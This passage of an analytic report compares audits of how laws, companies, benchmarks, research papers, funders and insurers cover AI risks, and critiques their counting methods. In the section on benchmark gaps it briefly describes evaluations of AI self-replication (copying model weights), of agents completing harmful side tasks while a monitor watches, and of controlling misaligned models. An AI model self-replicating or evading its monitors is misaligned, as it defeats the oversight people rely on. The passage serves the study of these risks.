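The decline is clearest for environmental costs, where the average score fell from 1.7 for models released in 2022 to 0.2 for those released in the first three quarters of 2025. The average for bias fell from 0.9 to 0.6 over the same period. It rose to 1.1 in the third quarter of 2025, though only 11 models came out then. These averages could also move because different companies were releasing models, so Reuel and colleagues compared successive releases from the same developer. Meta, for example, reported bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only mentioned them vaguely for its latest.

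Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at organizations that develop models. One said of bias that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay." Another said that companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. These interviews suggest that at least some of the omissions are deliberate. But some developers may run a test without publishing the results, and the audit can't distinguish them from developers that never ran it.

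Outsiders can fill only some of the gaps. They can test a released model for bias, but they can't find out how much electricity its training used or what its data labelers earned unless the developer discloses it.

### How the choice of corpus produces the gap

Prandi and colleagues' list of benchmarks helps explain the disagreement about bias. Of the five large developers whose tests they reviewed, only OpenAI and Anthropic used BBQ, a bias test with 58,492 questions. Counting questions makes bias look like one of the best-covered subjects, but counting developers gives two out of five, which is much closer to what Reuel and colleagues found.

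BBQ supplies about 97% of the bias questions. If Prandi and colleagues had left it out, bias would have fallen from 29% of all questions to 1%.

Prandi and colleagues left SecureBio's test of biological risk out of their six benchmarks, although it appears in the list alongside BBQ and the same two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, used it. They explain that they dropped tests of pure technical performance, such as coding and arithmetic, but that reason doesn't apply to SecureBio's test. Including its questions would have raised the count for weapons above 17.

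Reuel and colleagues' choices had the opposite effect. They looked at evaluation reports from the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research but excluded them because the reports cover subjects such as biosecurity, not social impacts. That makes sense for their question, but it means they could not have found out how well evaluations cover dangerous abilities.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how well researchers already understand the risk being tested. Of these, 170 (81%) test only for known problems, using predefined triggers such as a fixed set of prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers expect, and just two look for unforeseen behavior.

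Some of that imbalance is unavoidable because benchmark developers have to decide in advance what counts as a failure. But only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) include a description of their own weaknesses, such as the possibility that a model saw the questions during training. For the rest, auditors have to work out what the benchmark misses.

### Checking the zeros

The zeros are correct for the six benchmarks, apart from any questions that Gemini missed. They are not correct for AI testing as a whole. When Prandi and colleagues published their results in August 2025, public tests already existed for all three of the capabilities with no questions:

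- **Self-replication:** The UK AI Security Institute released RepliBench in April 2025. Its 20 families of tasks cover steps such as obtaining computing power and copying a model's weights to another machine.
- **Automated AI research:** METR's RE-Bench (2024) sets seven open-ended research engineering problems and compares AI agents with human experts who had eight hours for each attempt. OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) asks agents to reproduce the results of 20 research papers.
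- **Evading oversight:** SHADE-Arena (2025) tests whether an agent can finish a harmful side task while another model monitors it.

Developers were also publishing evaluation results. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 covers SHADE-Arena and tests of AI research ability, and OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 includes PaperBench. Developers had a reason to run such tests because the safety policies that METR studied in August 2024 already had thresholds for abilities such as autonomous replication and automated AI research.

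Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that developers commission specialized tests from organizations such as METR and Apollo. They reply that these tests are often confidential and are not part of a standard system of public accountability. This complaint is reasonable but narrower than their claim that no standardized method exists to detect these abilities. A regulator could have used RepliBench in 2025, but there was no set of tests that every developer had to run and report in the same way.

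Brundage and colleagues note that when outside assessors get access to confidential information, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An auditor who counts published reports will therefore miss some tests, and the others may make developers look better than the full set would.

Tests for AI agents have since become common enough for reviewers to compare them by risk. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) divides the risks into ten categories. It rates benchmark coverage as high for agents that misuse their tools, and moderate for direct misuse and for hidden instructions that hijack an agent.

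The zero counts for collusion and conflict between AI systems are more believable. Two of Yu and colleagues' 210 benchmarks can reveal unforeseen behavior, and one of these, LLMArena, has several models interact. They describe investment in such methods as limited, which fits the low counts for multi-agent risks in laws and company documents.

### Why counting questions misleads

If Prandi and colleagues had added RepliBench as a seventh benchmark, and Gemini had labeled every task as a test of self-replication, the category's average share across benchmarks would have risen from zero to 14%. That would have placed it fourth out of 22, just behind bias. But RepliBench has fewer than 100 tasks, so the category's share of all questions would still have been below 0.1%. Self-replication would therefore look like a priority or like something almost nobody tests for, depending on how the share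 was calculated.

Neither figure measures how much the tests reveal. Extra questions of the same kind make a score more precise, but they don't measure anything new. A model's score has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 questions and 0.3 points with 100,000. BBQ's 58,492 questions come from a few hundred templates that vary details such as the group a person belongs to, so they represent far fewer independent ideas about bias.

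The count of MMLU questions is also misleading. Prandi and colleagues counted 115,700, which matches the full public download, including 99,842 practice questions taken from other datasets. The test that developers report has 14,042 questions. So about half of the corpus is questions that don't count toward any score in a system card.

To solve one of RE-Bench's seven problems, an agent has to spend hours planning experiments, writing code, noticing what went wrong and trying again. Multiple-choice questions about machine learning cannot show this ability, however many there are. Yet if RE-Bench were in the corpus, its seven problems would count only as much as seven exam questions, or 0.004% of the total.

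The number of items in an agent test depends on what counts as an item. PaperBench has 20 tasks, but its graders check 8,316 separate requirements, so an auditor could enter either number.

Long tests may include too few problems to measure an agent's success rate precisely. If an agent solves four of seven problems, its true success rate on similar problems could be anywhere from 18% to 90%, at 95% confidence. A developer would want a larger set of problems to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

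Counts also ignore how often people encounter a problem. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common those requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 95% of test requests for hateful content and 85% of those for sexual content. But requests for sexual content were about 42 times as common. By this formula, the model would let through about 7 hateful requests per 100,000 conversations and about 900 sexual ones. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

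The coverage matrix would be more informative if it recorded, for each risk, whether any test could detect the ability or behavior involved, and which developers have run that test on their current models. Each developer would have a column, and a test with seven tasks could fill a cell as well as one with 58,492 questions.

### What safety researchers study

Audits of research papers depend just as heavily on definitions. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. The model labeled 2,182 papers as AI safety, and their share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, accounts for 34.9% of the safety papers. Control, scheming, tests of dangerous capabilities and biological risk together account for only 1.3%, or about 28 papers.

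Silva also found that only eight safety papers mention race and that none makes it central. Much of that result comes from the definitions. The model had to put each paper in exactly one field, and Silva defined AI ethics as including research on discrimination, so a paper about racial bias would normally count as ethics, however relevant it was to safety. Silva says the definitions are deliberate, since part of the argument is that the usual meaning of "safety" excludes these harms. Only 254 of all 69,290 papers (0.4%) focus on race, a more striking figure that doesn't depend on how safety and ethics are divided.

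*Brainrot* (2026) covers many of the same conferences with a broader definition and finds more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025, about 12% of the total. Discrimination and hate speech is one of the two leading topics in that count, along with "information hazards" such as leaks of sensitive data. The two studies therefore support opposite conclusions about whether safety researchers neglect discrimination. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) finds a similar split for other risks. Effects on workers and the environment are much more prominent in papers on AI ethics than in papers on AI safety.

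Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked for research on problems that arise once people are using a product. They collected 9,439 generative AI papers published by five companies and six US universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research. The companies' research increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for terms related to eight high-risk areas. The counts below give each institution partial credit for papers it co-wrote.

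| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including hallucination | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, addiction and similar behavior | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising, hiring and other commercial uses | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Strauss and colleagues report that these areas make up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Low figures are not surprising, because the percentages are of all generative AI research, most of which has nothing to do with safety. The table also doesn't support every part of their criticism of companies, since papers on accuracy make up about 1.6% of company output and 0.8% of university output.

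The search terms were also narrow. The medical list consists of "hospital," "health insurance" and "clinician," so the search would miss an abstract that mentions only patients and diagnoses. The behavioral list includes "addictive" and "persuasive" but not "companion" or "emotional dependence."

Even so, Strauss and colleagues found no papers on addiction or on relationships with chatbots, and *Brainrot* also argues that technical researchers overlook addiction and the loss of skills. The two studies use different methods, so their agreement is some evidence of a gap. But neither covers psychology journals, where much of the research on addiction is likely to appear.

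### Safety research at three companies

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorts 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into 11 approaches. Thirty-one papers were on making better use of human feedback, 19 on interpretability, 10 on robustness and 9 on safety evaluations. Five other approaches shared the remaining 11 papers. Multi-agent safety and the control of AI systems that may be misaligned had none.

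Unlike most gap analyses, Delaney and colleagues asked whether companies had a reason to fill each gap later, such as a better reputation, regulation or a more useful product. They concluded that progress might be slow without outside support on multi-agent safety, systems that are safe by design, and "model organisms," which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. They did not put control on that list. Within a year, researchers at Anthropic had helped create SHADE-Arena, which tests ways of monitoring untrustworthy models. The analysis of incentives turned out to be a better guide to what companies would do next than a count of zero.

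The categories describe research methods, so they are hard to match to risks. Interpretability might help with misalignment, unreliable performance and lack of transparency, or with none of them. Multi-agent safety is the exception because it corresponds directly to an MIT subdomain.

The first version of the study covered only 61 papers because a fault in the search code excluded relevant work. The corrected version covers 80, but IAPS's web page for the report, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, still gives the old number.

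Reviews that include informal work can still omit subjects. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers blog posts as well as papers, which matters because the field publishes so much online, but it leaves out misuse, policy and AI rights, among other subjects. Someone who used it as a corpus would find a gap in AI welfare that resulted from the reviewers' decision to exclude the subject.

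### Where the money goes

No thorough audit of AI safety grants by risk appears to exist. The best public overview, Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, updated in November 2026, lists 13 funders and groups the money by source. Its estimates total about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The totals count some money twice because funders give to one another, and many figures are guesses. The table shows the six largest funders.

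| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Biological and cyber defense, model safety, effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Mostly advice to large donors |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
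| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million | Safety and governance work in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly existential risk from AI |

Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit funder, lists AI welfare and multi-agent risks among its priorities. These risks have the lowest counts in US federal documents, and companies almost never acknowledge them. Manifund doesn't say how much funding each one receives, but an auditor who looked only at laws and company reports would not know that anyone was paying for this work.

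A few sources sort parts of the funding by subject or method instead. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, assigns 89 organizations supported by the Survival and Flourishing Fund to one or two causes each. About 86% of the $34 million went to AI and 7% to biosecurity, but all AI risks share one category. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, citing a LessWrong post, reports that 68% of the $28 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) granted for technical safety in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks. Longterm Wiki also reports that the funder's 2025 call for technical proposals offered about $40 million across 21 research areas. These categories don't show which risks a grant addresses, since a grant for evaluations could pay for tests of bias, hacking or weapons.

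Sorting grants by risk requires a complete list of them, but public grant records have large gaps. When Manifund checked Coefficient Giving's public database, it showed $240.6 million in 2026 grants from the funder's main AI fund. It did not include a $160 million grant to Resolution, equal to about two-thirds of the listed total. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but had not published a list by November. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has given an estimated $47 million since 2023, and Manifund's records itemize 9% of that.

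Pooled funds make double counting likely, because an auditor who counts both a fund's grants and its backers' contributions counts the same money twice. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million from backers including Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and OpenAI, but no public source breaks that total down by backer.

The auditor would also need a rule for grants that address several risks. Suppose a funder gives $3 million for interpretability research that could help with misalignment, robustness and transparency. If the auditor entered the full amount in each row, the table would show $9 million of coverage, while dividing it equally would put $1 million in each. The choice matters even more for training programs and general support, which may not be tied to any risk. Delaney and colleagues warn that a funder can't identify the best grants from even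 a good map of existing research, because the funder also has to judge whether an approach is promising or could do harm, and who is in a position to carry it out.

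## Which risks are repeatedly found under-covered

The table compares the audits' lists of thinly covered risks to show which ones recur. It has a row for every risk that 12 or fewer of the 684 federal documents in Hung and colleagues' audit treat in detail, or that three or fewer of the 100 largest companies in Saeri and colleagues' audit acknowledge. It also includes discrimination and privacy for comparison. The frameworks column gives the number of developers, out of 12, whose safety frameworks treat the risk as a main concern. In the last column, the shares of benchmark questions come from Prandi and colleagues, and the shares of release reports come from Reuel and colleagues. "Unknown" means neither of those two audits had a category for the risk.

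| Risk | Federal documents | Largest 100 companies | Developer frameworks | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 0% | 0% | 0 of 12 | Unknown |
| Multi-agent risks | 1% | 1% | 0 of 12 | 0% of questions |
| Power centralization | 3% | 0% | 0 of 12 | Unknown |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 5% | 3% | 0 of 12 | Unknown |
| Loss of a shared reality | 6% | 0% | 0 of 12 | Unknown |
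| AI pursuing its own goals | 6% | 2% | 4 of 12 | 0.4% of questions |
| Devaluation of human effort | 2% | 25% | 0 of 12 | Unknown |
| Environmental harm | 6% | 16% | 0 of 12 | 41% of release reports |
| Competitive dynamics | 37% | 0% | 0 of 12 | Unknown |
| Unfair discrimination | 13% | 41% | 2 of 12 | 29% of questions, 33% of release reports |
| Loss of privacy | 27% | 26% | 0 of 12 | 17% of release reports |

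Six of the 11 cells in the last column are unknown, mostly because of the audits' scope. Reuel and colleagues studied impacts that a developer can assess in the model itself, such as bias and energy use. They left out effects that depend on how people use the model, including inequality and the concentration of authority. Institutions may also have worked on a risk whose cell is unknown. For example, Anthropic published a welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but neither audit had a row for model welfare.

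Nine of the 11 entries in the frameworks column are zero, so we can learn little from it about any single risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that these frameworks focus on a subset of risks and put less emphasis on some prominent ones, such as unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. Outside raters seem to share the developers' view of what belongs in a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes Meta for not justifying its choice of risks, but it lists nuclear and radiological threats, persuasion, loss of control and AI research as the omissions, not concentrated power or interacting agents.

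### Risks that are low everywhere

Five risks have low coverage in every column where they were examined: AI welfare, multi-agent risks, power centralization, inequality and worse jobs, and the loss of a shared reality. Only multi-agent risks have low coverage in all four. Without the frameworks, the evidence for the other four risks comes only from federal documents and company statements.

Inequality and the loss of a shared reality are less severely under-covered than the other three risks. Federal documents mention each of these two about four times as often as multi-agent risks.

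### Risks that change places

A rank correlation measures how closely two lists agree on order. It is 1 if the order is identical and around 0 if the lists are unrelated. For the 22 risks with usable federal counts, the correlation between federal documents and the 100 largest companies is about 0.41. Excluding two risks, the devaluation of human effort and competitive dynamics, raises it to about 0.70. The lists differ most on these two risks, so excluding them was bound to raise the correlation, but they do account for much of the disagreement.

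Only 16 federal documents mention the devaluation of human effort, none in detail. A quarter of the largest companies acknowledge it, but the published examples suggest that they mostly treat it as a copyright problem. The search terms that Saeri and colleagues used for this risk also focus largely on copyright, with phrases such as "AI and copyright" and "training data rights." Twelve of the 25 companies are in the information sector, which includes media and software firms that own a lot of intellectual property. If the study had counted only harm to people who do creative work, the company figure would probably be much closer to the federal one.

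Competitive dynamics has the opposite pattern, covered by 251 federal documents but none of the largest companies. Companies often write about competition, and the search terms included "AI race" and "competitive pressure," so the coders probably saw many such passages and judged that they did not describe a race that makes AI less safe. A person checked the company decisions but not the federal scores, which may include bills about staying ahead of China. This difference in review could also help explain why governance failure is covered by 39% of federal documents but only 7% of companies.

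The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists environmental harm among the five least covered risks, but the low coverage is mostly in government documents. More than half of the large developers of general-purpose AI acknowledge the risk, and 41% of release reports address it.

Misalignment gets more coverage in documents about the most capable models, such as the developers' frameworks and the instruments that *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored.

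### How independent the agreement is

The federal study and the company study both used language models to code documents against MIT's 24 categories. Each has eight authors, three of whom (Saeri, Slattery and Thompson) worked on both. But the models came from different companies, and the documents have almost nothing in common, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain why both studies found so little on multi-agent risks or power centralization.

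Overlapping definitions could explain part of the low count for multi-agent risks. Mastercard warns that diverging national standards could create "compatibility and trust challenges between systems using agents from both camps." Saeri and colleagues present this as an example of governance failure, but it could also count as a multi-agent risk, since MIT's definition includes a lack of shared information and trust between agents. The only company among the largest 100 with the multi-agent label is in the information sector, and Mastercard is in finance, so they did not count it there. Adding Mastercard would only raise the count from one company to two.

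Two other teams, using different catalogs, also found multi-agent risks under-covered. Prandi and colleagues, most of them at Sapienza University of Rome, found no benchmark questions about these risks, and Delaney and colleagues found no multi-agent safety papers from three leading developers. Delaney and colleagues did find papers on how AI agents interact in general, particularly from DeepMind, so the gap was specifically in safety work. This is the best supported of the recurring gaps because it appears across laws, companies, tests and research.

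The evidence that power centralization is under-covered is weaker. The closest independent result is in *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, which reports low coverage of economic risks, a broader category.

An independent check on AI welfare would be hard to find because only 3% of the frameworks in MIT's repository include it. An auditor who starts from another catalog will probably be using one that doesn't list it.

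*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) tests whether MIT's categories themselves make social risks look rare. It uses GPT-4o to sort the harms reported in 12,385 news articles from six countries into MIT's seven domains. Socioeconomic and environmental harm was the most common domain in the US articles, at 37.3%, and human-computer interaction was the least common across the whole sample.

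Journalists therefore seem to write a lot about risks that legislators and companies mention less. But the study reports results only by domain, and the socioeconomic domain includes governance failure and competitive dynamics as well as inequality and concentrated power. At least 39% of federal documents would count as covering this domain by the same measure, because that many mention governance failure. Allaham and colleagues would need to publish results for each subdomain to show whether the news covers inequality or concentrated power more than legislators and companies do.

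### Explanations for the pattern

Privacy and security are well covered, but federal AI documents rarely mention concentrated power, job losses or environmental harm. Hung and colleagues and the MIT AI Risk Initiative both suggest that government documents favor risks that fit established regulatory categories. The coverage of privacy and security supports this, but the gaps don't, because competition, employment and environmental law are also well established.

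Hung and colleagues also suggest that officials may be avoiding overlap with existing rules. If so, a low count could mean that a law already deals with the risk.

Hung and colleagues' figures don't support their expectation that risks in established categories receive more practical detail. Only 26% of documents that mention privacy and 22% of those that mention security treat the risk in detail, compared with about 30% of mentions overall.

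Another explanation is that **nobody is clearly responsible for the risk**. Hammond lists diffuse accountability and liability for harm among the problems that multi-agent systems raise. If two companies' agents interact and cause a loss, each company can blame the other.

Saeri and colleagues found no apparent relationship between a company's responsibility for a risk and whether it acknowledged that risk, which complicates this explanation. The experts on the Delphi panel rated how responsible different kinds of companies are for addressing each risk, from 1 to 5. For multi-agent risks, they gave 4.7 to both general-purpose AI developers and companies that deploy AI. That was the deployers' highest score for any risk, yet only one of the 96 deployers among the largest companies acknowledged these risks. Responsibility for misalignment is among the clearest, with a score of 4.9 for general-purpose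 developers, but only 15% of them acknowledged it.

The explanation fits power centralization better, since no type of company scored above 4.2. Addressing that risk may naturally fall to governments, but they rarely mention it in their documents either.

**Diffuse or slow harm** is harder to trace to one product or event, and some laws exclude it by design. California's SB 53, for example, requires a single incident. Environmental harm is also slow and widely shared, but many developers discuss it. Electricity use is relatively easy to measure, and companies already have sustainability reports to put it in, whereas concentrated power has no equivalent measure.

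Incentives to disclose may matter as much as the type of harm. The developers Reuel and colleagues interviewed gave low priority to social impact reporting unless it helped people adopt the product or a rule required it. That could explain why companies often acknowledge discrimination, which can lead to lawsuits, but not the loss of a shared reality.

Hung and colleagues offer **political dispute** as a reason for the low counts on social risks, but the evidence from the news study is mixed. Right-biased US outlets covered socioeconomic and environmental harm in 25.7% of their articles, less than any other group. Right-center outlets covered it the most, at 40.2%, so coverage doesn't simply fall from left to right.

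Political disagreement can also increase attention to a risk. Allaham and colleagues found that discrimination and toxicity received the most coverage from right-biased outlets (36.1%), followed by left-biased ones (24.9%). The two groups often had different complaints, such as AI that is unfair to conservatives or mortgage software that rejects applicants of color. In Congress, disagreement should block laws more than proposals, since a single member can introduce a bill. The federal study counts both, so disagreement alone poorly explains its lowest counts. Comparing proposed and enacted documents for each risk would test this better.

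**Novelty** could explain why institutions under-cover multi-agent risks and AI welfare, which are rare even in researchers' own lists of AI risks. It doesn't explain why they under-cover power centralization, which they have had time to notice, since at least 21% of the frameworks in MIT's repository include it.

If novelty is the main reason for a gap, the gap should shrink as the subject becomes familiar, and there are early signs of this for multi-agent risks. Version 2 of the Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework, a voluntary scheme for companies, has included explicit questions about AI agents since May 2026. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), published in August, gives practical guidance to organizations whose agents interact with others. It assumes that an organization governs at least one of the agents and does not examine cases where the people in charge break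 the agreed rules. The federal study's documents end in January 2026, so the study could not have included any later government response.

Tests for loss of control have also become easier to find since Prandi and colleagues' audit. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) brings together 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks, grouped under the four main risks in the EU Code. The Code gave researchers a reason to collect these tests and headings to group them under. Concentrated power and AI welfare are not among the four risks, so the Code does not yet give researchers the same reason to collect tests for them.

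## From mentioning a risk to acting on it

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The AGORA archive's entry for it, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, lists nine risk factors and 22 governance strategies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. AGORA marks it as defunct, but an auditor who counts mentions without checking the status will still count all nine risks as covered by the government.

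AGORA's *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the order that replaced the revoked Biden order. The new order requires officials to review policies that came from the old one and suspend them if necessary. Because the corpus includes both orders, the number of federal AI documents goes up when the government withdraws a protection.

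### Words without duties

A bill often opens with findings or a preamble that names several dangers without requiring anything. The Emerging Technology Observatory flags these segments as "non-operative" in AGORA's data, but Hung and colleagues' published rubric has no rule about them. A bill that lists loss of privacy among its findings and then funds a research center could therefore score 2 on privacy. An auditor could drop the flagged segments, rescore the documents, and see how much of each count comes from these passages.

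Pending bills protect nobody, and they can stay pending for a long time. Hung and colleagues give examples of enacted documents that took more than a year from proposal to enactment, with a maximum of 664 days. By comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

Counting only enacted documents helps, but an enacted document isn't always binding. AGORA labels a document "enacted" if an authority has approved it and put it into effect. For example, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) gives an enactment date for the White House's plan, a policy statement that nobody outside the government has to obey.

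Even a binding duty can require very little. Hung and colleagues describe documents that order an agency to write a roadmap for managing security flaws but give no criteria for judging the result. They suggest that some of this may be "symbolic governance," in which a government acknowledges a risk without setting enforceable terms. They also suggest, more charitably, that legislators may keep a text short so that regulators can adapt it, since a very specific rule can lock in the wrong safeguard. A short text is therefore weak evidence that a duty requires little. It is more useful to check whether anyone could tell that an agency or company had failed to comply.

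The usual problem in company reports is boilerplate, standard wording that would fit almost any business. Suppose a company writes that its use of AI "may expose us to legal and reputational harm." An auditor can replace the company's name with a competitor's and ask whether the sentence is still true. If it is, the sentence is poor evidence that anyone at the company has examined its own systems. Saeri and colleagues cite research on environmental reporting that found companies may disclose strategically instead of changing what they do.

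### A race to avoid or a race to win

Competitive dynamics is harder to code because the same words can describe a danger or a goal. A document that discusses a race but not the loss of safety doesn't meet MIT's definition.

Several prominent federal texts discuss the race only as something to win. The introduction to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) says that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race." The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which replaced Biden's order, aims to "solidify our position as the global leader in AI." Both documents are in AGORA and fall within the dates of the federal study. Neither passage mentions that haste could make AI less safe.

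The word "risk" isn't enough to show coverage either. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a framework for assessing how competitive the United States is, warns that nations that fall behind in the global AI competition "risk losing economic advantages and global influence." A coder who looked for "competition" near "risk" would find both words and could easily mark the row as covered, even though the danger described is losing the race.

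A government can fund safety research while trying to win a race, and the Action Plan does include safety measures. AGORA's summary lists interpretability research, evaluations of AI systems and biosecurity work, so the plan may well deserve credit on other rows.

Hung and colleagues do not report how many of their 251 documents on competitive dynamics warn against a race and how many call for winning one. Of the 251, 210 mention the subject only briefly. If all 210 called for winning the race, breadth would fall from 37% to 6%, and competitive dynamics would drop from fourth place to a tie with the loss of a shared reality.

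That is the extreme case, and the true figure is probably somewhere in between. Anyone could narrow it down quickly, since the MIT AI Risk Initiative's online map lets readers open each document and see how the language model classified it. Reading a random 50 of the 251 documents would estimate the share that warn against a race to within about 12 percentage points. For this row, coders should also record whether each document warns against the race, favors it, does both or does neither.

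### Naming a risk in order to exclude it

An insurance document can name a risk in order to exclude it from coverage. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, add-ons and exclusions, and gave each of the 1,430 pairs one of four codes.

| Code | Cells | Share of all cells |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer publicly claims to cover the threat | 243 | 17.0% |
| The policy neither clearly covers nor excludes it | 127 | 8.9% |
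| The insurer excludes it | 91 | 6.4% |
| Not applicable, or no public position | 969 | 67.8% |

The insurer takes a clear position in 334 cells, but in 91 of those (27%) it says it won't pay. An auditor who counted every clear position as coverage would therefore overstate how much is covered.

The mistake is easiest to see with individual products. The insurer AIUC sells a policy that publicly covers 44 of the 55 threats, while W. R. Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion removes cover for 39. The two documents would look almost equally thorough by a simple count of the threats they address.

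For some threats, customers are better off when their policy doesn't mention AI. An older cyber or professional liability policy that doesn't mention it might still pay for a loss that AI caused, depending on how a court reads the policy. Leung and colleagues call this "silent-AI exposure." When an insurer adds an AI exclusion, the policy mentions AI for the first time, but the customer loses any protection the older wording gave. This is happening with "shadow AI," employees' use of AI tools that their employer hasn't approved. Several products in the study exclude it, and none affirmatively covers it.

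Even an insurer that intends to pay may cover only part of a loss. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost $25 million after criminals used a fake video of an executive to get staff to transfer money. A company with Coalition's deepfake add-on could claim the costs of responding to such an attack, but whether it could recover the stolen money would depend on the wording of its crime insurance. From a cell marked "covered" for deepfake fraud, a customer can't tell which of these losses the insurer would pay.

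Leung and colleagues coded what insurers publicly claim, because the contracts themselves are rarely public. A product page advertising cover for AI hallucination was enough for them to count a cell as covered. They therefore treat the 243 covered cells as an upper limit and expect a study of contracts to find substantially fewer.

Laws contain exclusions too, such as the EU AI Act's exemptions for military systems and for research before release. A coverage matrix needs a separate code for these exclusions, because coding them as either "covered" or "not mentioned" would be wrong.

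### Giving points for enforcement

The matrix published in April 2026 scores 21 laws, declarations and company policies on whether they act on each risk or only mention it. An instrument gets 1 point for referring to a risk, 2 for provisions against it, and 3 for provisions with enforcement. Hopeful language in a preamble gets 1 at most. The average score is only 0.64, and 2% of cells have the top score. In nearly nine in ten cells, the instrument either doesn't mention the risk or uses language that requires nothing.

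Surprisingly, company policies do best on alignment and control and on security and conflict. Anthropic's safety policy averages 2.3 in both categories, and Google DeepMind's framework does about as well. The EU AI Act, which carries the threat of fines, averages 1.3 and 0.5 respectively. Both companies score far lower on economic risks, with Anthropic at 0.3 and Google DeepMind at zero. The matrix's author argues that companies write most about risks that also threaten their business, and little about risks they contribute to, such as market concentration.

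These averages conflict with the author's statement that no voluntary framework scores 3 on any risk. If that is true, no company could average more than 2.0, so either some company provisions did score 3 or the averages are slightly too high. Even capped at 2.0, Anthropic would score well above the AI Act. One person assigned all the scores, and a second scorer might have caught the mismatch.

The scale's deeper problem is that it combines detail and legal force in one score. Suppose a law has enforceable rules on one of four risks and ignores the others, for an average of 0.75. A company that writes a detailed but voluntary policy on all four averages 2.0. The policy scores higher because it covers more risks, even though only the law can compel anyone to comply. Scoring how much a document requires separately from who can enforce it would show this difference.

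Scoring each document alone also misses how one document can make another more enforceable. California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. A voluntary policy can therefore become partly enforceable even if its text stays the same. The developer can still change the policy if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

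A law can also get the top score years before its rules are enforced. Some of the AI Act's 3s are based on conformity assessments, the checks that a high-risk AI system must pass before a company can sell it. According to Saeri and colleagues, the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later. An auditor should record when a duty starts to apply and leave that duty out of any count of current protection until then.

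### Matching risks to measures

A blank cell can mean that nobody knows how to reduce a risk, or that people know how but nobody is required to do it. Telling these apart requires a list of measures as well as a list of risks.

Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) made such a list in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*. They extracted 831 mitigations from 13 well-known documents from 2023 to 2025, including government guidance, a draft of the EU's Code of Practice and academic reports. They sorted the mitigations into four categories with 23 subcategories.

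| Category | Mitigations | Share | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Model safety engineering (38) |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | |

The researchers had hoped to use language models for much of this work. The models missed some mitigations, merged others and made some up, so people checked every extraction and classification.

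The categories describe what an organization does, such as testing a model or protecting whistleblowers, but not which risk this reduces. The team tried sorting the mitigations by risk but found that more of them fit a scheme based on the AI system's life cycle and the kind of action.

Seven of the 13 documents explicitly link their mitigations to risks. One, for example, links an "AI alignment validation system" to the risk of AI pursuing its own goals. Two more make the link only by naming a risk in a measure's description, and four make no link. The seven documents with explicit links contain 539 of the 831 mitigations (65%), which would give an auditor a decent starting point for matching risks to measures.

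With the links in place, the auditor can ask up to four questions about each risk and stop at the first "no."

| Question | If the answer is no, what is missing |
|---|---|
| Has anyone proposed a measure against this risk? | Research |
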